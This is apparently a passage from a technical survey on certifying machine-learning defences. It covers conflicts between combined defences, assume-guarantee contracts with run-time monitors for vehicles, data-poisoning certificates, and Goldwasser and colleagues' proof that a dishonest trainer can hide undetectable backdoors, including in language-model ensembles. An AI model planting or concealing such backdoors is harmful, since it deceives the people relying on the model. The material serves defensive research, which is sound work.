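One defence can rely on a weakness that another defence removes. To prove that a stolen model is its own, a company might watermark a classifier by training it to respond to a secret stamp, which is a backdoor planted for a good purpose. A later defence against backdoors can remove the watermark too. On pictures of clothing, the watermark worked on 99.91% of stamped images when it was the only defence. After the developers fine-tuned the model on clean data to remove backdoors, it worked on 10.18%, about the same as in a model that never had a watermark.

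Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con's predictions with the results of eight combinations of defences from earlier research, and seven were correct. They then tested 30 new combinations on pictures of clothing and faces, running each five times. They counted a conflict if either defence became noticeably less effective on either set of pictures. Def\Con predicted 27 of the 30 results correctly. A simpler rule, that defences conflict only if they act at the same stage, predicted 16 correctly according to the paper's detailed counts, although its text gives 18.

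These figures make Def\Con look safer than it is. Of the 30 combinations, 22 had no conflict, so always predicting "no conflict" would have been right 22 times. Def\Con detected five of the eight conflicts and wrongly classed the other three combinations as conflict-free. Changing the defences' settings later resolved one of those three.

The most serious miss involved adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes parameters that seem to support a backdoor.

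| | Clothing: ordinary accuracy | Clothing: accuracy under evasion | Faces: ordinary accuracy | Faces: accuracy under evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 86.9% | 76.6% | 73.4% | 37.4% |
| Adversarial training, then pruning | 90.4% | 46.0% | 80.3% | 0% |

A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have thought pruning had improved the model. Def\Con classified the pair as compatible because adversarial training doesn't use any weakness that pruning removes. Duddu and colleagues suspect that some parameters store both the backdoor and what the model learned from altered examples, so removing one damages the other. None of the settings they tried resolved the conflict. A method based only on each defence's purpose can't detect this kind of dependence.

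### When a third defence matters

Sharma and colleagues used their Landseer framework to measure many more combinations, with CIFAR-10 photographs and a small image classifier. For each combination, they compared the results with and without a given defence. They ignored changes of less than 2% and called changes of more than 5% severe. The software then searched for the smallest combination in which a change appeared, to separate the defences that caused it from those that were merely present.

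Sharma and colleagues compared their results for 15 pairs of defences with earlier findings. Eight of the pairs conflicted, including adversarial training followed by backdoor removal, which also conflicted in Duddu and colleagues' experiments. For three pairs, Landseer found a conflict where earlier work had reported none. Sharma and colleagues think differences in the exact techniques, images or measurements may explain this. Whether adversarial training conflicts with fingerprinting may therefore depend on which version of each defence is used.

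Timing can matter as much as the type of defence. Removing backdoors after adversarial training caused a conflict, but removing unusual records from the data beforehand improved both defences. Overall, defences that acted before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations, though Landseer counts improvements as interference too.

Some results for large combinations are hard to interpret. In one combination of five defences, adding a fingerprint check seemed to improve robustness to evasion by more than 5%. Duddu and colleagues classify fingerprinting as a defence that leaves the model unchanged, in which case it shouldn't affect robustness. Random variation between training runs may be a better explanation than a real interaction.

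The effect of changing the order of defences is more informative. Sharma and colleagues applied two defences to the training data, one that removed unusual records and one that added watermarks. Their order made no important difference when they were used alone, but when adversarial training followed, removing unusual records first made watermark detection much better. The filter may discard some watermarked records when it runs second, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

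This result is a problem for methods that check defences two at a time. Duddu and colleagues extend Def\Con to larger sets by looking for conflicts between pairs, and argue that this loses nothing important. They tested five sets of three defences, all built from pairs that had worked together, and reported that the sets worked. But if a third defence can make the order of the first two matter, a developer can test every pair, find no conflict, and still combine the defences in an order that weakens one of them.

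## Can a contract stand in for a neural network in a larger proof?

The failures in the previous section came from parts interacting in ways that no guarantee covered. Engineers who verify large systems try to close such gaps by writing a *contract* for each part, which states what must be true of its outputs if its inputs meet a given assumption. If a neural network satisfies a simple contract, a proof about the whole system can use the contract in place of the network's millions of parameters.

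### The assume-guarantee rule

Divide a system into a network N and everything else, M. Let P be the safety requirement, and let A be a condition on what the network passes to M. The assume-guarantee rule has two premises:

1. Any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P.
2. N satisfies A, whatever it is connected to.

It follows that M and N together satisfy P. Every run of the combined system contains a run of N, and connecting N to M can't make N do anything it couldn't already do. So A holds in that run by the second premise, and P holds by the first. The argument considers one run at a time, so A and P must be trace properties, which an auditor can check on a single run. The argument therefore doesn't apply directly to non-interference.

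*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) illustrates the rule with a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. One contract guarantees that the car stops in time if the network's label is "red". The other must guarantee that the network labels red lights correctly, which nobody can prove for every possible image. The paper proposes grouping similar training images into clusters and proving that the label stays the same throughout a region around each cluster. For an image outside the proven regions, the car would need a fail-safe action, such as braking.

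### A steering network in a crosswind

The rule works best when the network has few inputs. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, applied it to a simulated car that a network steers along a straight road. The wind can shift by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network reads the latest sensor value s and the previous one r, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. Its contract is

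|output − (r − 2s)| < 1.25 for all s and r between −3.25 and 3.25.

So the network must stay close to a simple steering formula, r − 2s. The old position and velocity then cancel in the equations for the car's motion. The car's next distance from the centre of the road is at most the sum of the wind shift (1), three sensor errors (0.25 each; the formula counts one of them twice) and the network's deviation from the formula (less than 1.25). The total is less than 3. The next sensor reading is therefore within 3.25, so the contract applies again at the following step, and the car never leaves the road.

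A specialised solver checks that the network satisfies the contract, and a general proof checker checks the rest of the proof. Daggitt and colleagues completed the car proof in four different proof checkers, and used one of them to prove that a medical device with a network controller is safe. The contract covers every reading in the range, including readings an attacker chooses, provided the sensor error stays within 0.25.

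### A camera on a taxiway

A camera image has far too many possible values for this kind of check. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading angle from a camera image. A controller uses these estimates to go straight, turn left or turn right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

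They put the controller and a model of the plane's motion in M, and the camera and network in N. With perfect estimates, M was safe. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and had software compute the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding condition on the network that still keeps the plane safe. The software works in four steps:

1. It combines the controller and the plane's motion, allows every possible estimate at each step, and marks as errors all states in which the plane breaks a safety rule.
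2. It works backwards, also marking any state that can lead to an error without a further estimate from the network.
3. It merges states that look the same from the outside, and marks a merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
4. It removes the errors. The remaining sequences of estimates are the ones the network may produce.

The weakest assumption allows some wrong estimates. In the coarsest version, the plane's position and heading each fall into one of three bands, which gives nine possible estimates. When the plane is far to the right and pointing further right, only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, so all three are acceptable, even though two are wrong. A certificate that the network's answer never changes would be stricter than this system needs.

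The assumption is also small. In the coarsest version, it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and plane. In the finest version, which has 303 possible estimates, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and plane. A laptop computed this larger assumption in about 82 seconds.

### Checking the assumption at run time

The second premise is still unproven, since proving that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption for every camera image is infeasible. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead use the assumption as a monitor, which checks each estimate as it arrives and aborts the run if that estimate would break the assumption. The first premise then guarantees that the plane doesn't leave the taxiway before the monitor intervenes.

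This monitor has no access to the plane's true position, but in the coarsest version its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the plane can safely reach. In effect, it tracks the plane from its starting point and the commands so far, which works because each command in the model has exactly one result. A gust of wind or a slippery patch could put the real plane somewhere else, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The crosswind proof is stronger in this respect because it allows for wind.

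The monitor can also make the system useless by stopping it too often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated how often it would intervene, using TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images. For both versions of the network they examined, the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. This isn't surprising, because in one set of recorded error rates the network had a 68% chance of placing a plane in the middle when it was far to the left. Stopping is probably acceptable for a taxiing plane, but a system with no safe way to stop would need a different response.

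### Bounding the risk when the light changes

A designer who can't prove the assumption can measure how often the network is wrong. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. So they built a separate table of error frequencies for each lighting condition and combined it with the models of the controller and plane.

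The analysis divides time into blocks of 20 steps, each either bright or dark. For every starting state, a block's summary gives the probability that the plane fails during the block and the probabilities of where it ends up otherwise. Multiplying the summaries as matrices gives the result for any sequence of blocks. The table shows the highest probability of failure over two blocks when the plane has at least a 90% chance of starting in the central band and pointing straight ahead.

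| First block | Second block | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed data | Mixed data | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single error table for all images, as earlier work did. This approach greatly overstates the risk in good light and understates it in the dark.

If nobody knows the order of the blocks in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the plane's starting position with two properties. From any start that satisfies φ, every type of block fails with probability at most ε, and the planes that survive satisfy φ again. The probability of failure over k blocks, in any order, is then at most

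1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

This resembles the multiplied success rates discussed earlier, but it doesn't assume that failures are independent, because ε applies to the planes that survived the previous block. For mixtures of bright and dark blocks, they found a suitable φ with ε = 0.306. The bound is 51.8% for two blocks and 97.4% for ten, so it soon becomes almost uninformative. The 51.8% can be lower than the table's 55.1% because φ is a different starting condition. In bright light alone, a stricter starting condition gives ε = 0.01 and a bound of 9.6% for ten blocks.

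The calculation also assumes that the chance of each error depends only on the lighting and the plane's current state. A smear on the lens could cause the same error in every frame, but the calculation would treat those errors as unrelated.

### Networks that feed a reasoning step

In some pipelines, several networks each recognise one thing, and a logical step combines their outputs using known facts. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cat classifier and an animal classifier, with the rule that every cat is an animal.

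Suppose an attacker raises the first classifier's probability of a cat to 90%, while the second classifier's probability of an animal stays at 10%. Before the rule applies, "cat and animal" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, "animal but not cat" has 0.01, and "neither" has 0.09. The rule excludes "cat but not animal", which had the other 0.81. The final probability of a cat is 0.09 / 0.19, or 47%, so the attack fails. If the attacker also raises the second classifier's probability of an animal to 50%, the final probability of a cat is 82%.

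The contract at the interface limits how far each classifier's probability can move. Yang and colleagues get this limit from randomised smoothing. If a smoothed classifier reports probability p and the attacker changes the image by at most C, the new probability lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ),

where σ is the noise level. For example, a change of size σ can lower a probability of 0.9 to 0.61, but no further.

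The next step is to find the worst final answer that these ranges allow. The final probability is a fraction Z₁/Z₂, where Z₂ is the total weight of all combinations of true and false answers, and Z₁ is the total weight of those in which the conclusion is true. Dividing the largest Z₁ by the smallest Z₂ gives a valid but loose upper limit, because it lets the attacker make one change for Z₁ and a different one for Z₂. Yang and colleagues tighten the limit by adding the same adjustment, λ times the attacker's change, to the logarithms of both sums. The adjustments cancel if the two changes are the same, so the limit is valid for any λ. Their software tries many values of λ and keeps the lowest limit.

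This can take a lot of computation. With 25 classifiers, there are about 34 million combinations of answers. Yang and colleagues proved that checking the robustness of the reasoning step is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their method therefore requires rules simple enough for software to compute the two sums exactly.

The test used photographs of primates, with classifiers for 18 kinds of animal and 7 broader groups. The rules defined which groups contained which animals and which categories excluded each other. The table gives the share of answers certified as correct at noise level 0.25.

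| Size of change | Classifiers attacked | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

These gains depend on limiting the attacker to a randomly chosen 10% to 50% of the classifiers, but anyone who alters a photograph that all 25 classifiers read can affect all of them. A second experiment, on stock-market news, attacked every classifier, and the rules still helped. But it changed the classifiers' confidence scores directly and didn't establish how far an altered article could move them. Neither experiment measured the full guarantee, from a change in a shared input to the final answer.

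In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) sped up the calculation by turning the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications. They attach the circuit to the networks and run an ordinary network verifier on the combined system. The resulting limits are looser than exact ones, but only slightly in a test that added five handwritten digits. The method certified 76.67% of those sums, compared with 78.31% when the rules were treated exactly.

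They also applied it to two networks that read the same dashcam image. One detects red lights and cars ahead, and the other chooses whether to accelerate or brake. The verifier checks that the networks' outputs still obey the rule "brake if there is a red light or a car in front". It certified 96.82% of images when each pixel value could change by 0.00001, 82.64% at 0.0001, and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The method found no proofs at that level, but this doesn't mean that every image can be attacked.

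Even a successful proof here does not rule out an important attack, because the rule refers to the red light that the first network reports, not the one on the street. If an altered image hides the light from the first network and makes the second accelerate, their outputs satisfy the rule while the car drives through a red light.

### Passing safety evidence from components to systems

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a broader scheme that records test results, proofs and other evidence in the same format. Each record contains the property, the measurement method, the result, the test conditions, and a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset. A "composition calculus" computes a new component's record from the records of its parts, and a deployment system blocks any release whose records don't meet a written policy.

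Zhao's worked example is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 from a source with an accuracy of 0.80. The calculus takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

That is correct as an average, but an average isn't a useful limit on an attack. As noted earlier, a single poisoned document can steer a model's answers, and one among 10,000 barely changes the average.

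Another suggested rule gives a voting ensemble the lowest robustness score among its members, so models with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would form an ensemble that scores 0.6. This can be too optimistic, although Zhao calls it conservative. By the Fréchet bounds, the two models may both be right on as few as 40% of images under attack, and the ensemble could score that low if it is wrong whenever they disagree.

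The calculus also links claims, so a claim that the chatbot is truthful counts as valid only if the records for data accuracy and retrieval quality are in order. The assume-guarantee rule would need a proof that these records are also sufficient, but a chatbot can retrieve accurate documents and still misstate them. The scheme is more convincing as record-keeping, since the fingerprints make it hard to attach an old test result to a changed model by mistake.

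### Which contracts cover an attacker

Suppose someone paints a pattern on the taxiway that makes TaxiNet estimate, in every frame, that the plane is centred and pointing straight ahead. The run-time monitor's guarantee still holds, because its proof allowed any sequence of estimates. At worst, an attacker who controls the image can force the monitor to abort. But the failure probabilities from the scenario method no longer apply, because they describe errors on recorded images without the pattern. The method still covers an attacker who can only switch the lights on and off, since its bound holds for any order of bright and dark blocks.

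Collecting more data doesn't remove this limitation. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of moving a system to a new environment. It models the network's errors with ranges instead of single probabilities, computes a lower limit on the chance of safe operation, and uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely it is that the true error rates lie within those ranges. This gives a warning if the new environment is unlike the old one, but the data can't reflect an attack that happens after it is collected, such as someone painting the taxiway.

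| Method | What an attacker may choose | What rests on measurements or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswind contract | Wind and sensor errors within the limits | Nothing |
| Taxiway monitor | Every estimate | How often the monitor aborts |
| Scenario method | The order of lighting conditions | The network's errors in each condition |
| Ranges checked in a new environment | Error rates within the ranges | Whether the true rates lie within them |
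| Primate classifiers with rules | Image changes up to a fixed size | Which classifiers the attacker reaches |
| Chatbot evidence records | Nothing | All the scores |

The first two methods also depend on an accurate model of how the vehicle moves. Published safety proofs often leave such conditions unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of assumptions in research on systems that combine software with physical machinery, found that explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare and that safety guarantees often left the link between reliable perception and safety implicit. Those proofs supply the first premise of the assume-guarantee rule but only assume the second.

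## Does an inference certificate survive poisoned training data?

Like the contracts in the previous section, ordinary certificates against evasion describe a finished network and take its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as given. The proof is therefore still correct if a supplier poisoned the training data, but the weights may give a fraudulent invoice and every similar page the label "pay". The certificate doesn't prove that clean training data would have led to the same label, because proving that requires starting from the training data.

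### Training and prediction as one function

FullCert, the method of Lorenz and colleagues, gives such a proof by treating training and prediction as one long calculation. It replaces every number in the calculation with an interval that contains all the values an attacker could cause. A pixel value of 0.5 that the attacker may change by up to 0.001 becomes the interval from 0.499 to 0.501. Each addition, multiplication and ReLU unit has an interval version, which returns an interval that contains every possible result.

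After training, each weight is also an interval, so the software has in effect trained infinitely many models at once. It then runs the new page, also represented as intervals, through these models. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the label is safe against changes to the training data and the new page together.

### One weight, followed through training

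The smallest possible model multiplies an input x by a single weight w. Suppose it has one training example, with input 1 and target output 1, and an attacker may move that input anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The weight starts at 0, the loss is ½(wx − 1)², and the step size is 0.5. Each training step then replaces w with

w − 0.5 · x(wx − 1).

After one step, the weight is 0.5x, which lies between 0.45 and 0.55. For the next step, interval arithmetic puts wx between 0.405 and 0.605, so wx − 1 lies between −0.595 and −0.395. Multiplying by x and by 0.5 gives a range from −0.327 to −0.178. Subtracting this from the weight puts the new weight between 0.45 + 0.178 ≈ 0.63 and 0.55 + 0.327 ≈ 0.88.

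The true range is only 0.72 to 0.77. To reach 0.63, the training input would have to be 0.9 in one part of the calculation and 1.1 in another. The interval method allows this because it doesn't track which numbers came from the same input. The gap between the computed and true ranges widens as training continues.

| Training steps | Weight, by intervals | Weight, true range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
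| 2 | 0.63 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.64 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| 6 | −0.19 to 2.07 | 0.91 to 1.06 |

The same model shows how an inference certificate can fail. With clean data, the weight after two steps is 0.75. Suppose the model answers "hold" when its output is at least 0.66 and "pay" otherwise, and an attacker can lower a new input from 1 to 0.9. The output falls to 0.675, so an ordinary certificate for "hold" is correct. Poisoning the training data alone lowers the output only to 0.72, so a poisoning certificate is also correct. But an attacker who does both lowers the output to about 0.65, which changes the answer to "pay".

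If the threshold were 0.6, the double attack would fail. FullCert still couldn't certify the answer, because its intervals allow an output below 0.57.

### Why the intervals only grow

When interval arithmetic subtracts one range from another, the width of the result is the sum of the two widths. Each training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weight, so in interval arithmetic a step can widen the weight's interval but never narrow it. Real training often narrows the range, because a step raises a weight that is far too low more than it raises a weight that is nearly right.

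Lorenz and colleagues identified another problem, which arises once the interval contains the best weight. The gradient could then have either sign, so the method has to allow for movement in both directions. In the example, the best weight for clean data is 1, which is inside the interval after three steps. The lower limit then starts to fall, and by the sixth step it is below zero. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that fewer and smaller training steps give tighter results.

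FullCert's results reflect these difficulties. The paper tests classifiers on Two-Moons, a set of points that form two interlocking half circles, and on MNIST 1/7, which contains only handwritten ones and sevens. With training from scratch, FullCert certified correct answers for 75% of the Two-Moons test points when every training and test value could change by up to 0.001. It certified 60% of the digits when values could change by up to 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Guessing between two digits is right half the time.

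The results improved when training started from a model that had already learned from 100 untouched examples. A company with a small set of documents it fully trusts could do the same. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, although the software rounds its calculations.

### Tighter bounds on smaller models

The obvious remedy is to track which numbers belong together. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) describes a whole training step as one optimisation problem and uses a solver to find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. It returns to intervals only between steps. In the one-weight example, this gives 0.72 to 0.78 after two steps, almost the true range.

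With clean test inputs, MIBP-Cert certified 81.4% of Two-Moons points when training values could change by 0.01, compared with 71.5% for FullCert. For changes of 0.001 or less, the two methods were within one percentage point. The solver can also handle threat models that aren't defined by a simple distance. In a health survey of 714 older adults, Lorenz and colleagues allowed for the possibility that people had reported their mental health as one level better than it was, and 91.5% of the model's predictions were guaranteed not to change.

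*Abstract Gradient Training* goes further by solving several or all of the training steps together. In one experiment with 128 training points and a ten-weight model, the attacker could flip one label. The widths of the ten weight intervals added up to 339.7 with interval arithmetic, 198.5 when the solver treated each step exactly, and 15.3 when it solved the whole run at once. Solving the whole run took 54 minutes, while interval arithmetic took about two seconds.

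Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, included the final predictions in the same problem. The solver finds working attacks and also proves a limit on the damage any attack can do, which serves as the certificate. When the worst attack it finds reaches that limit, the company knows exactly how much damage is possible. Sosnin and colleagues tested models with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training points. On a set of half circles with 100 training points, they found the exact answer within an hour for up to five flipped labels. Earlier methods certified nothing in these tests, partly because the datasets were so small that each poisoned point had a large effect.

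These methods assume that the training run uses the same starting weights, settings and order of examples whether or not an attack occurs. That assumption holds if a supplier replaces a stored invoice, but adding an invoice may shift all the later documents into different batches. The attacker may also respond to training as it happens, for example if the company keeps retraining on new invoices. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) gives certificates against such attackers, but only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers.

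### Many models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* takes a vote among separately trained classifiers, so its proof does not need to track the training process and works for any kind of classifier. In tests on handwritten digits, it certified more than *Abstract Gradient Training* at every attack size. However, it required 3,000 models and about 20 hours of computing, while *Abstract Gradient Training* took a few seconds. The guarantee is also much weaker on harder images. The method could certify half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs against only nine inserted images, compared with more than 500 for digits.

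A vote certificate for a stamped invoice guarantees only that the invoice, with its stamp, gets the same label as it would have after clean training. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* says that voting protects against backdoors if the stamp would not fool classifiers trained on clean data. If the stamp would fool them too, the certificate guarantees the wrong label.

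The company could close this gap by certifying the individual voters. Suppose it trains 100 classifiers on separate parts of its documents, and an ordinary certifier proves that 80 of them label every page within ε of the received invoice "hold". If an attacker inserted or removed ten documents, at most ten classifiers would have been different with clean data. At least 70 of the 80 would have been the same and would have labelled the original page "hold", and the other 30 couldn't outvote them. The received page therefore gets the label that clean training would have given the original, even though the company has neither the clean data nor the original page. The two certificates combine here because every poisoned classifier is counted as a lost vote, and the remaining certificates apply to classifiers the attacker didn't affect.

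The argument holds only if most classifiers are accurate and certifiable after training on a hundredth of the data, which is hard to achieve on difficult images.

*Bagging* trains each classifier on a random sample of the training data instead of a separate part, so the samples may overlap. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows that this ordinary technique gives a certificate. If a company has 50,000 documents, 20 of them doctored, and trains each classifier on 100 random ones, only about 4% of the classifiers have a doctored document in their sample. The certificate is probabilistic because the company has to estimate the vote from a limited number of random samples.

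BagFlip, a 2022 method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, extends bagging to attackers who change both the training data and the input at inference. FullCert also covers both, but according to Lorenz and colleagues, BagFlip allows an attacker to change a few values completely, while FullCert allows tiny changes to all of them. In their comparison, each method did well against its own kind of attack and poorly against the other. BagFlip also needs about 1,000 models, works only with values from a fixed list, and can be wrong with a small probability. A supplier who stamps a corner of a page is closer to BagFlip's attacker, and one who faintly retouches the whole scan is closer to FullCert's.

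### Voting at larger scale

Partitioning normally assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a voter. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many flipped labels each voter can withstand. With this method, on CIFAR-10 images that the ensemble classified correctly, ten partitions withstood a median of 219 flipped labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 partitions.

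This result casts doubt on the usual advice to split the data as finely as possible, since each part can become so small that one label controls its voter. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones. It also covers only poisoned labels. The networks received features from another model trained on the unlabelled photographs, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues assume are clean.

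Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied partitioning to language models that choose tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and used each part to adapt a separate copy of a model with about a billion parameters. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose a different valid tool. This is close to the most that 500 votes can guarantee, so the copies must have been nearly unanimous. Even so, the ensemble chose the correct tool only 67% of the time. Running all the copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single copy.

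Longer answers are harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it, so its certificate assumes that those are unchanged. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify the tokens in order and use the smallest number of poisoned examples that could change any of them. In tests with 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, ordinary voting guaranteed an average of about six unchanged tokens against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine.

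| Method | Change to the training data | Covers a change to the later input? |
|---|---|---|
| FullCert | A small change to every value | Yes |
| MIBP-Cert | Any change the solver can express | No |
| *Abstract Gradient Training* | A limited number of altered, removed or replaced examples | Yes, if the calculation includes it |
| Partitioning | A limited number of inserted or removed examples | Only with certified voters |
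| BagFlip | A few changed values or labels | Yes, for a few values |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | Flipped labels | No |
| Ghitu and Wicker | A limited number of changed examples | No |

Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee covers only the data used to adapt the model. All 500 copies started from the same original model, so a backdoor already in it could influence every vote.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

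The certificates for training also assume that whoever trains the model follows the stated procedure (the next section covers machines that break it). A company that buys a finished classifier can't be sure of this, and inspecting the classifier may not help. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

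One of their constructions works for any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a check to the classifier so that it gives the trainer's chosen answer when certain fine details of the page form a valid signature, and otherwise behaves as before. A tester who can only submit pages would have to forge a signature to notice the change.

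Someone who reads the program might find the added check, but another construction hides the backdoor even from a person who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain methods that learn from randomly chosen features of the input. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers.

If a trainer can change the label of almost any page with an alteration smaller than ε, a sound certifier must refuse to certify almost every page at that distance. If the same certifier usually certified pages for an honestly trained model, anyone could use it to tell the two models apart, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient method can do that. So for models of this kind, an efficient and sound certifier must usually fail to certify pages for the honest model too.

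The company can still rely on any certificate it gets, since soundness doesn't depend on the trainer's honesty. If the certifier refuses to issue one, the model might have a backdoor, or the certifier might just be weak. Passing many attack tests is no evidence that the model is free of such a backdoor.

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies the classifier's vote over noisy copies of the page, not its answer on the original page. The noise would usually destroy a delicate signature, but a trigger larger than the certified radius, such as a visible stamp, may still work.

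### Robustness inherited from a pretrained model

Many companies download a large pretrained model and adapt it to their own task. The approach that takes the least compute is to leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a new final layer. The pretrained network turns a page x into a list of numbers g(x), called its representation. The new layer multiplies this representation by its weights W to produce the scores f(x) = W · g(x).

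Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that the label y stays the same at an altered page x′ if, for every other class j,

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ |f(x)_y − f(x)_j| / ‖W_y − W_j‖,

where W_y and W_j are the rows of weights for the two classes. Suppose "hold" scores 0.8, "pay" scores 0.2, and the two rows differ by a distance of 3. The right-hand side is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, so the label is safe if no allowed change to the page moves the representation by more than 0.2. This is the gain-and-margin rule again, with the pretrained network as one stage and the new layer as the next.

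The condition works for any final layer, including one trained on poisoned documents. If the company has a proven limit on how far the representation can move, that limit still holds after the poisoning, because the pretrained network hasn't changed. The company only has to recompute the right-hand side with its actual weights. If the condition holds, small changes to the page can't alter the label, but the label may still differ from the one clean data would have produced. To rule that out, the company also needs a poisoning certificate for the final layer, which is a much smaller problem than certifying the training of a whole network.

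Nern and colleagues also proved that the average increase in loss under attack is at most the average movement of the representation times a number that grows with the weights in W. In their experiments, this limit was about 9 to 55 times the increase they measured. Keeping the weights small reduced the increase, as the theorem suggests. With a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the increase in loss on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.74 to 0.46.

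Robust pretraining didn't guarantee a stable representation on new kinds of images. Nern and colleagues took a network trained to resist attacks on ImageNet photographs and attacked it on images from other collections. The attacks moved its representation by an average of 2.75 on photographs of natural scenes, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on pictures of clothing. Almost no image in the last two collections met the condition for a safe label. These measurements are not certificates, because a stronger attack might move the representation further.

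*Abstract Gradient Training* examined possible poisoning of a partly frozen network in an experiment on eye scans. The researchers first trained the network on three of four types of scan to resist small changes to its input. They then retrained only the final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them of the fourth type. About 600 of the 3,000 scans of the fourth type in each batch could have wrong labels before the certified accuracy fell to that of the original network. The retrained network was far more fragile when the scan it was classifying could also change. Even without poisoning, changes of 0.009 brought its certified accuracy below 50%.

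### When every layer changes

Nern and colleagues' guarantee relies on a limit on how far the pretrained network's representation can move. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which changes the representation, so the limit doesn't apply to the adapted model.

The loss can be large even if each layer changes only a little. Suppose ten layers each have a gain of 1, and fine-tuning adds a matrix with a gain of 0.1 to each. Each layer can then have a gain of up to 1.1, so the limit for the whole network rises to about 2.6. If the final margin stays the same, the certified radius falls by more than 60%. In the experiments by Duddu and colleagues described earlier, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data could also wipe out a trained-in watermark almost completely, so a developer shouldn't expect trained-in robustness to persist by default.

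Freezing most of the network can weaken protection against poisoning. Ghitu and Wicker compared two versions of their tool-choosing ensemble, both trained by keeping the original weights fixed and adding small trainable matrices beside them. An attacker needed to poison a median of 249 examples when every layer had these matrices. When only the last three layers had them, the median fell to 163 and accuracy fell from 67% to 54%. The less accurate copies probably disagreed more often, which left the attacker fewer votes to overturn.

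## What can be guaranteed when training runs on untrusted machines?

The training certificates described so far assume that every machine carries out the training correctly. A Byzantine worker might not, and how much the damage can be limited depends on how the machines divide the work.

In *data parallelism*, each machine holds a full copy of the model and a share of the data, as in the invoice service. Each machine sends the server an update for averaging, usually a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how the loss changes as each weight changes.

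### Averages that resist a minority

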